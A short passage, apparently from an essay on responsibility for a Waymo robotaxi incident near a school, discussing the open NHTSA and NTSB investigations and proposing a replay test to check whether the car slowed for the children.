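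NHTSA's investigation appears to still be open, and the NTSB's preliminary report does not give a probable cause. If someone at Waymo approved driving at 17 mph beside a queue of school traffic, knowing that a child might run out, the company can meet the tracing condition, and people can argue about whether the decision was reasonable. If nobody considered that risk, there was a gap in active responsibility before the girl opened the car door. Either way, Waymo has a duty to prevent a repeat. It can start by replaying the approach to the school without the children and the queue. If the car still drives at 17 mph, it was not slowing down for them.
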